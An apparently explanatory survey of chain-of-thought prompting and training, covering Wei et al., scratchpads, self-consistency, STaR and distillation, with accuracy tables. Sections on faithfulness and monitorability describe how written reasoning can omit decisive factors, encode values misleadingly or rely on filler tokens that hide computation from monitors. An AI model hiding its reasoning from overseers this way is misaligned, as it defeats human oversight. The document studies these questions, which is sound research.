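# Chain-of-thought reasoning as a prompting method and as training data

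## What a chain of thought is and how it can be used in training

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It became widely known as a prompting method after Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that putting a few worked solutions before a question led large models to write out their own steps and get more answers right. Developers have since used chains of thought in training. They fine-tune models on them, reward them for writing a chain of thought, train small models on text written by large ones, and train models to write shorter chains. A reasoning model is one that has learned to write a long chain of thought before answering, with checks and changes of approach. This long chain of thought is called a reasoning trace.

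People also read chains of thought, or have another model read them, to find out how a model reached its answer and whether it is misbehaving. This works only if the text is reliably connected to the computation behind the answer, and every way of training on chains of thought can strengthen or weaken that connection.

### Tokens, sampling and depth

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "5 + 6 =", a competent model gives "11" nearly all of the probability and very little to "12", "10" and the rest of its vocabulary. A decoding program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The program can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Kolaitis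 and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that the model's own computation is deterministic and only the draw is random. Sampling can therefore produce many different chains of thought for the same question, some right and some wrong.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a sequence through a fixed number of layers. Within each layer, every position can use information from earlier positions, so a longer sequence means more total work but not more consecutive steps. A result from the top layer cannot return to the bottom layer within the same run, so a single run cannot complete a calculation that needs more dependent steps than the layers can perform.

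Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. Once the model has written "6", that token enters the next run at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers for the next step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. With T written steps, the number of serial computations can rise to T instead of being capped by the network's depth. They trained shallow transformers to combine long series of permutations of five objects, a task in which each step needs the result of the one before. Models that wrote out the partial results learned the task, while those without written steps mostly stayed near 20 percent accuracy, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. Other models received the same partial results as extra training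 labels but did not write them into the sequence. They still did poorly, so the richer training signal does not explain the gain.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer an analogy. Someone stands before a problem on a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds, and may add one word before each reset. Whatever is to survive has to go on the board. The person will probably write down results, leave out the mental arithmetic behind them, and perhaps use private abbreviations. For a language model the tokens are the board. (Models do store internal vectors from earlier runs to save time, but they could recompute all of these from the tokens.)

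Complexity theory makes the difference sharper. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on idealised transformers with a fixed number of layers and modest numerical precision. When these transformers answer directly, they can only solve problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of constant depth can handle. If they can first write a number of tokens that grows polynomially with the length of the input, one standard variant can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. A logarithmic number of steps is still not enough for problems such as connectivity in a directed graph, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). These separations rest on standard but unproved conjectures, and they concern what some setting of the parameters could compute, which training may not find. Looped models, discussed in *A Formal Comparison Between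 Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), are an exception. They run their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly and so gain serial steps without writing anything, which is a form of latent reasoning.

Extra tokens can help even when they carry no result forward, since each adds a position at which the layers can compute in parallel. In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted models to write only dots before the answer, and accuracy was about the same as without them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on three synthetic tasks and found that meaningless filler raised accuracy for some of them, by up to 13 percentage points. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that gains grow with the amount of filler, then level off, and decline at very long lengths.

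### One solution in four roles

In a word problem from Wei and colleagues, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? A written solution might be "2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, 5 + 6 = 11, the answer is 11." This text can be used in four different ways.

To use a chain of thought in a prompt, the user places an example question about tennis balls and its worked solution before a new question, about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. In Wei and colleagues' illustration, the model wrongly answered 27 when the example gave only the final answer, but worked through the steps to reach 9 when the example included them. Prompting does not change the model's parameters.

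In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the solution is a target. The training program gives the model the question x and the solution y, and checks at each position how much probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5 after "2 cans of 3 balls make", that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9, it would add 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. The formula gives all tokens equal weight, including "balls" and "6", and has no term for how the model produces them. A model could in principle learn to reproduce the wording of a solution while computing the answer some other way.

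In reinforcement learning, the model is given only the question and writes its own solutions, say four of them. Three end in 11, and one adds 5 and 2 before multiplying by 3 and ends in 21. A program compares each result with the known answer and scores it 1 if they match and 0 if not. A policy-gradient update then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of the better attempts become more probable in their contexts and those of the worse attempts less probable. In a simple version, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average score. The average here is 0.75, so each right attempt gets +0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, builds on this kind of comparison.

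When a program checks the result, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through wrong steps, such as "5 × 2 + 1 = 11", earns as much as the proper solution. A process reward scores individual steps and could give the faulty attempt a lower score, but someone has to judge the steps.

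Finally, a developer may train a model to shorten or omit its written steps, because they take time and money to generate. The developer can fine-tune the model on "5 + 6 = 11" and later on "11" alone, or subtract a little reward for every extra token. A current model can still solve this problem without the steps, because it can do the sum in a single run. A model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve without any written steps. Longer chains of dependent calculations are still limited by the model's depth, and any work that does move out of the text happens in internal vectors, where a reader cannot follow it.

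### Teachers and students

People can write the solutions used for fine-tuning, but often another model does. Training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The student can learn to match either the teacher's probabilities or the text it generates.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the probabilities. Their example is a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives it only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and such ratios reveal how the teacher generalises. The student therefore trains on the whole distribution, by minimising the cross-entropy − Σₐ q(a) log p(a), where q(a) is the teacher's probability for answer a and p(a) the student's. Since the interesting probabilities may be close to zero, Hinton and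 colleagues divided the raw scores z of both networks by a "temperature" T before converting them:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature T spreads the probability more evenly. On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another test, the smaller network saw no 3s during distillation, but after a correction to a single parameter it still recognised 98.6 percent of them.

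A student can also be trained on the teacher's text, which carries less information than its probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had a large translation model translate the training sentences and trained a small model on the results with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. In the cross-entropy formula, this sets q to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality, even though a single translation represents very little of what the teacher computed. In a German–English experiment, the chosen output held on average 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability. Anyone who can read a teacher's solution to the tennis-ball problem can train on it, while matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's numerical output.

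Either way, the student usually trains on sequences it did not write. If it later makes a mistake such as "2 × 3 = 5", no training example shows it how to continue. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a remedy called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) sets out a version in which the score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for a token minus the logarithm of the student's probability. Training makes a token more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The update is much like the one in reinforcement learning, except that each token gets its own score.

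### Needed, faithful, legible, monitorable

Someone who reads the tennis-ball solution may make four assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true: that the model needed the steps, that the steps reflect what produced the answer, that the words mean what they appear to mean, and that an overseer could use the steps to catch misbehaviour.

Necessity is whether the model needed the chain of thought to give its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a chain of thought as necessary if the probability of the same answer without it is below 1 percent. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects what caused the answer. Legibility is whether a human can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes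 legibility from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning. A chain of thought in a language the user cannot read may have full coverage but no legibility.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a given property of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see, so it depends on both the observer and the property. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores it by multiplying the share of positive cases that a monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears.

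A chain of thought can be readable without being necessary. On the tennis-ball problem, a current model can settle on 11 before it writes a word, and the solution it then writes may be a rationalisation. Levy and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which the text is necessary but misleading. They use the Catalan numbers, a series that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that computes the series step by step needs the numbers it has written, but it would work equally well if it added 10 to each number when writing and subtracted 10 when reading. The page would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who took those figures at face value would be wrong about every one. A reader can learn even less from filler tokens, which have no content. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler let one model, Claude Opus 4.5, satisfy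 a hidden arithmetic constraint without losing accuracy on its main task.

A model that has to reason in writing can still leave out information that affects its answer, which makes its reasoning harder to monitor. Bürger and colleagues tested this with ordinary-looking text by asking Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. They sampled many chains of thought with and without a single line of the patient's record. If the model is right 50 percent of the time with the line and 40 percent without it, then at least a fifth of its right answers with the line, (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, depend on it. By this measure, at least 19 percent of right answers depended on the patient's sex, and at least 24 percent on an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". The model almost never used either in its written reasoning, even on cases where it could not reach the diagnosis without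 writing.

They then added the line only at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This reproduced about 7 percent of the effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence came through the written reasoning, which the attribute had biased without being mentioned there. The experiments cover harmless attributes and models of up to 31 billion parameters. They also rest on the assumption that a monitorable chain of thought should mention any factor with a measurable effect.

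A chain of thought can also be faithful without being monitorable, or the reverse, though the evidence for this is thinner. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied models that looked for security flaws in code. Interfering with an internal direction linked to one of the stated reasoning steps changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the step mattered to the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the trace and the reference answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42 percent of the time. Always giving the most common grade would have scored 53 percent. In a second study, on questions with a misleading hint from an authority, a monitor correctly identified the answers that the hint had changed, but seven analyses of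 the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the change. A rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the trace may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success.

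## 2017 to 2022: written steps become a prompting method

Researchers used written solutions as training data years before they put them in prompts. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written solution, or rationale. About a third came from material for exams such as the GMAT and GRE, and paid online workers wrote the rest by adapting existing questions.

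Their model was a pre-transformer recurrent network that wrote its solutions by generating a small program. Some instructions output the next word of the rationale, and others did a calculation. For a question about drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards, one instruction computes the number of possible pairs, 1,326, and the next writes that number into the solution. The data contained no programs, so the training procedure had to search for instructions that would reproduce the text. Programs leading straight from question to answer could take far too many forms to search, but each new word of a rationale needed only a short calculation or none. Without the rationales, the model did not learn the task at all.

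With instructions for calculating, Ling and colleagues' model answered 36.4 percent of the test questions correctly, mostly those that needed only one or two operations. Standard networks trained on the same rationales without these instructions stayed at about 20 percent, which is chance with five options. At that scale, written steps did not help a network that could not carry them out. Ling and colleagues also argued that their rationales were more faithful than explanations written after a decision, because the model derived its answer from them. Their design partly supported this claim because a fixed interpreter ran the calculations, which a language model lacks when it writes "5 + 6 = 11".

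### Fine-tuning on solutions and scratchpads

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used pretrained language models and a cleaner dataset, GSM8K. It has 8,500 school mathematics problems, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and people wrote the solutions in their own words. Cobbe and colleagues chose everyday language over bare equations partly because they expected it to give insight into the models' "internal monologues".

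Researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, on problems with written solutions. A version with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2 percent when they trained it to give the answer alone. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80 percent, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They got better results by training a second model, a verifier, to choose among 100 attempted solutions.

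In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the intermediate states of an algorithm into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model first writes 6 and a carry of 1, then 8 and a carry of 0, then the answer. The researchers fine-tuned models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while models with one improved steadily as model size increased.

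A scratchpad can also record the execution of a computer program, listing the values of the variables after each line. Nye and colleagues found that this helped only with enough training data. When they fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python tasks, it correctly predicted the results of 5.1 percent of the test programs with a scratchpad and 10.3 percent without one. They then had the model write about 17,000 more programs and ran them through a Python interpreter, which recorded every step. Training on these records raised the scratchpad score to 17.3 percent, while training on the results alone lowered the score without a scratchpad to 5.1 percent. Further data raised the scratchpad score to 26.6 percent.

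The scratchpad models had seen more information during training, which could have explained their advantage on addition problems. To test this, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use a scratchpad and trained them to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad, so the benefit came mainly from writing the steps while answering.

Some experiments used no training, only a few worked examples in the prompt. With four examples, the large model evaluated 20.1 percent of polynomials correctly, compared with 8.8 percent without written steps. This was already a form of chain-of-thought prompting, but someone had to design a format for each kind of algorithm.

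### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues wrote eight short solutions in ordinary sentences, like the one about tennis balls, and put them before every question in four sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K. For a fifth set, the multiple-choice questions from Ling and colleagues, they took four solutions from its training data. They tested GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. For comparison, they also gave the models the same examples with only the final answers. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that some of these models solved.

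| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
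| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM's 56.9 percent slightly exceeded the previous best of 55 percent, which Cobbe and colleagues had reached with a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a verifier. Written steps helped most on problems that required several operations. On single-operation problems, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1 percent with or without them. They lowered scores on some tasks, and GPT-3 fell from 79.5 to 73.5 percent on a set of commonsense questions.

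Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues reported that the method starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, and described it as an ability that emerges with scale. Their own figures make the threshold less definite, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM already tripled its score with the method. The jump within GPT-3 also reflects more than size. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the largest version had different fine-tuning data from the smaller ones.

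Three variations on the prompt tested why the steps helped. The figures are for the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K. It scored 6.5 percent without steps and 14.3 percent with them.

- **Equation only.** The model wrote an equation before its answer and scored 5.4 percent. On simpler problems an equation did help, but GSM8K questions are hard to translate in one go. Asked about a player who scores 4 points and then 25 percent more in the second half, the model wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". In sentences, it found the 5 points of the second half and then the total of 9.
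- **Dots.** The model wrote as many dots as the equation had characters, and scored 6.4 percent.
- **Reasoning after the answer.** The model gave its answer first and the steps afterwards, and scored 6.1 percent. If the examples had helped only by bringing relevant knowledge to the fore, the order should have mattered little.

The last result is the most direct evidence that, on average, the answers depended on the steps, because the same kind of text did not help when it came after the answer. The effect was clearer in a coin-flip test, where LaMDA had to work out whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. It was right 99.6 percent of the time with steps before the answer and 50.2 percent with steps after it.

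Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found the reasoning sound in all but one or two. They warned against expecting this on other types of question, because a model is unlikely to reach the right number by accident but can easily get a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question right for the wrong reasons. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, a little under half needed only a small correction.

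The wording of the examples generally had a modest effect. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored between 14.3 and 17.6 percent with solutions written by three different people, and about 12.6 percent with solutions taken from the dataset itself. The effect was larger on some other tasks. On the coin task, accuracy was 71.4 percent with one person's examples and 99.6 percent with another's. For reversing a list of five items, two team members could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that led the model to solve the task perfectly.

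### One sentence, or forty attempts

Kojima and colleagues used no examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then added a second phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a numerical answer. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Prompts with eight examples that gave only answers scored 15.6 and 33.8 percent. Adding handwritten steps to the examples raised the scores to 48.7 and 93.0 percent, so the one general sentence achieved most of the gain that handwritten steps did.

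The method worked well only when the added sentence encouraged reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 alternatives on MultiArith. Accuracy was 77.3 percent with "First," and 57.5 percent with "Let's think", but 18.8 percent with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5 percent with "Abrakadabra!" The method did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

A short phrase cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the model must have learned to write such solutions in training. Kojima and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what the training data contained. They found a similar gain with PaLM, from 12.5 to 43.0 percent on GSM8K, so the effect is less likely to be due to a peculiarity of one company's fine-tuning. The phrase also removed the need to write examples by hand. In the same year, a method called STaR fine-tuned models on reasoning they had generated themselves.

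Another improvement came from asking more than once. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the prompts with eight examples but sampled 40 solutions to each question and took the most common final answer. If a₁ to a₄₀ are the answers, the method returns

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where the term in the sum is 1 if attempt i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise. If three attempts at the tennis-ball problem end in 11 and one in 21, the method returns 11. Wang and colleagues reasoned that many correct routes lead to the same answer, whereas mistakes tend to scatter.

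On GSM8K, the vote raised PaLM's score from 56.5 to 74.4 percent and the best OpenAI model's from 60.1 to 78.0 percent. The latter is almost the 80 percent that Cobbe and colleagues had projected would require a model with 10¹⁶ parameters. The vote required no training on the dataset, but it used 40 times as much text per question. Weak models gained less, with UL2 rising from 4.1 to 7.3 percent.

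Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned higher probabilities. After a correction for length, this gave PaLM 74.1 percent, no better than a simple majority vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. Like an outcome reward, the vote does not depend on whether the steps are correct.

### Why the steps help

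The depth limit of transformers offers one explanation. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied it to ordinary mathematics. One of their tasks was to evaluate an arithmetic expression, with all numbers taken modulo a prime so that they stay small. Modulo 7, a written solution might run:

(2 + 3) × 4 − 1 = 5 × 4 − 1 = 6 − 1 = 5

Each written step carries out one operation in the expression and copies the rest. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot give the final value directly for expressions of every length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and the standard conjecture that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. With polynomial width, such a transformer can directly solve only problems in TC⁰, and evaluating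 expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹.

Feng and colleagues showed by construction that a transformer with five layers and constant width can still write out the whole solution, however long the expression. Each token requires little computation. Attention, which lets a position draw on earlier ones, finds the next operation and copies the unchanged symbols, and the rest of the layer looks up the result, such as 5 × 4 = 6 modulo 7.

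They proved the same for systems of linear equations, where four layers suffice, and for a broad class of problems that can be solved by combining solutions to smaller subproblems. In experiments, transformers trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60 percent accuracy. Those trained on written solutions learned the tasks and also handled inputs longer than any in their training data.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes t tokens can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in t steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that proofs of this kind use the written tokens as a log of the machine's actions. The transformer adds up the logged movements to find the machine's current position on its tape, then works out the next action.

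The length of a chain of thought also limits how much a transformer can compute. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n cannot solve a problem that needs more than about t² + n² steps. If the chain grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. If the chain grows with the square of the input's length, the transformer can decide whether one point in a directed network can be reached from another. Without written steps, transformers cannot do either in general, assuming the usual conjectures hold. The constructions use slightly modified transformers, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that very long chains would be impractical for a large model.

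These theorems explain why some long problems need written steps, but they do not show that GSM8K problems need them, because those problems take at most eight steps and the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. A large network might have enough layers for eight steps and still fail because it never learned to combine them in a single run. Writing would then help by breaking the problem into small predictions that each resemble something in the training data. Nye and colleagues suggested that writing also helps because a written digit is exact, while small errors in internal vectors can accumulate.

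### What the examples teach

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) found that chain-of-thought prompts keep most of their benefit even when the reasoning in their examples is invalid. Much of the benefit evidently comes from showing the model what kind of text to write rather than teaching it how to reason.

Worked examples still have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues put examples from a commonsense quiz before the MultiArith problems, GPT-3 solved 27.0 percent, compared with 88.2 percent when the examples were arithmetic. On other multiple-choice questions, where at least the answer format matched, GPT-3 scored 31.9 percent with the same quiz examples and 39.0 percent with suitable ones.

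*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025), a position paper, makes the stronger claim that asking for steps merely constrains the model to imitate the form of reasoning it saw in training. This view would predict that invalid examples can work. But imitation does not rule out computation. Feng and colleagues trained transformers to imitate written solutions, and each line the transformers imitated carried out part of the calculation.

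The faulty steps were in the prompt, and a model can follow their format while writing correct steps of its own. The finding therefore does not contradict the evidence that models use what they write. The theorems also do not settle whether a given chain of thought is faithful, since a trained model need not work in the way they describe. The results from these years make it likely that writing steps first often changes the answer, but they do not establish which steps matter or whether the model uses them as a reader would assume.

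### Prompting models that already reason

Results from Kojima and colleagues gave an early sign that asking a model for steps would lose its value. When they added "Let's think step by step" to a prompt that already had eight worked solutions, accuracy rose from 48.7 to 51.5 percent on GSM8K and fell from 93.0 to 92.8 percent on MultiArith. The examples had already led the model to write its steps, so the added request made little difference.

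Reasoning models write their steps without being asked, and Meincke and colleagues reported in 2025 that explicitly requesting steps adds little to their accuracy. The gains of 2022 came from prompting models that could write useful steps but usually did not. Developers have since trained models to write them by default.

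## 2022 to 2023: models are fine-tuned on written steps

Fine-tuning a model to write its steps takes thousands of solutions with the steps written out, and most datasets contain only questions and answers. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes two major limits on the approach. Such data is hard to create, and a model trained on a single dataset may learn accidental patterns in it instead of learning to reason. In 2022, researchers began using language models to write the solutions. Some used the model they were training, and others used a much larger one.

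### STaR: a model trained on its own solutions

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on solutions it had written itself. They started with questions whose answers they knew and a handful of worked examples. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats a loop:

1. Put the worked examples before each training question and let the model write a rationale and an answer.
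2. Keep the rationale if the answer is right.
3. If the answer is wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in the correct answer, but leave the hint out of the stored question.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept so far in this round.
5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

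Step 2 is a form of rejection sampling, in which a model generates attempts and those that fail a check are discarded. Step 3, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, lets the model also learn from questions it cannot yet solve. In one of their prompts, the question is where people put grapes just before checking out, and the option "grocery cart" is labeled as correct, so the model only has to justify that choice. The question is stored without this label, so the next version of the model learns to write the justification as though it had led to the answer.

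Hints helped most at the start. GPT-J initially solved fewer than 1 percent of two-digit additions, but solved 32 percent after one round with hints. After 16 rounds of STaR, it solved 89.5 percent of additions of numbers with up to five digits, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained on answers alone. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

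| Method, all with GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, examples with answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompted, examples with written steps | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR scored close to the 73.0 percent of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. But when Zelikman and colleagues left the worked examples out of the fine-tuning data and used no hints, the score was 60.9 percent, hardly better than training on answers alone.

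The final model had learned from only 28.7 percent of the GSM8K training problems because it could not solve the rest, and hints supplied just 0.5 percent. It scored 10.7 percent on GSM8K, about half of what Cobbe and colleagues achieved by fine-tuning a GPT-3 of the same size on human-written solutions.

### Filtering as a policy gradient

STaR uses only ordinary fine-tuning, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let the model with parameters θ write a rationale r̂ᵢ and an answer ŷᵢ to question xᵢ, whose correct answer is yᵢ. The expected total reward is

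J(θ) = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

where the expectation E runs over everything the model might write. Each possible text contributes its probability p times its reward. Training changes only the probability, and the gradient of a probability can be rewritten as ∇p = p ∇log p. This gives

∇J(θ) = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇log p_θ(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first factor is 1 if an attempt has the right answer and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by it has the same effect as deleting the wrong attempts from the training set. The second factor is the direction in which fine-tuning on the attempt's text would move the parameters.

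For the four attempts at the tennis-ball problem, filtering gives the three right ones a weight of 1 and the wrong one a weight of 0, whereas subtracting the average score would give them +0.25 and −0.75. STaR therefore never directly trains the model to make a wrong solution less likely. A question that the model always gets right also keeps its full weight, which subtracting the average would reduce to 0.

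STaR follows the formula only approximately. It takes the model's most probable solution instead of a random sample, makes many updates on the same batch of text, and restarts from the pretrained model in each round.

Hints can also be described in terms of probability. If a model made unlimited attempts and kept the successful ones, its rationales would follow the distribution

p(r | x, y) ∝ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

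which favours rationales that the model is likely to write and that make the correct answer likely. Asking for a rationale with the answer in view is a cheap way to approximate this distribution, but a model that already has the answer may write a rationale that does not support it.

Later work dropped some of STaR's details but kept its filter on rationales. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups STaR with methods that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023 and Singh and colleagues in 2024, and describes the core of the approach as fine-tuning on rationales that led to correct answers.

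### Right answers with bad reasons

The filter checks only the final answer. This works well for addition, where a faulty calculation almost always gives a wrong result. On CommonsenseQA, however, a model can pick the right option 20 percent of the time by chance, and about 30 percent of the time with simple word associations. Zelikman and colleagues found many poor rationales attached to correct answers. For a question about where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home, the model wrote: "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree." Other rationales only restated the question.

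Hints caused a further problem. In some experiments, Zelikman and colleagues included examples with hints in the training data so that the model would not forget how to use them, and the model learned that the hinted option was always right. One question was about a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the dataset's official answer is "train station". The model's written steps supported the airport, where people wait for flights, but its final answer was the train station, which evidently came from the hint.

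At higher sampling temperatures, GPT-J more often reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. After it was trained on these samples, its addition scratchpads became meaningless. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out bad reasoning, and expected the problem to be worst for yes-or-no questions.

In a small study, 20 crowd workers ranked rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30 percent more likely to rank the trained model's rationale higher. This is some evidence that the rationales became more convincing, but not that the model used them to reach its answers.

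### Solutions from a larger model

GPT-J could learn only from problems it managed to solve or justify. A larger model can solve more problems, and four papers tested how much a small model gains from training on the larger model's solutions. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) collected solutions from GPT-3 by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) prompted PaLM and GPT-3 with eight worked examples. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) sampled 30 solutions to each question from GPT-3 to get more variety. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained the small model to give answers and rationales separately.

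The table compares students trained on the teacher's written steps with students of the same size trained on answers alone. It lists two tests from each paper, chosen to show how much the benefit varies. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Paper | Teacher | Student | Training data | Test | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 420 questions | MultiArith | 15.0 | 33.3 |
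| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 9,741 questions | CommonsenseQA | 76.2 | 56.8 |
| Magister and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion | T5, 11 billion | 5,337 solutions | GSM8K | 8.1 | 22.0 |
| Magister and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion | T5, 11 billion | 1,319 solutions | StrategyQA | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | OPT, 1.3 billion | 30 solutions per question | QuaRel | 59.0 | 83.8 |
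| Li and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | OPT, 1.3 billion | 30 solutions per question | CommonsenseQA | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Hsieh and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion | T5, 220 million | full training set | ANLI | 43.6 | 49.6 |
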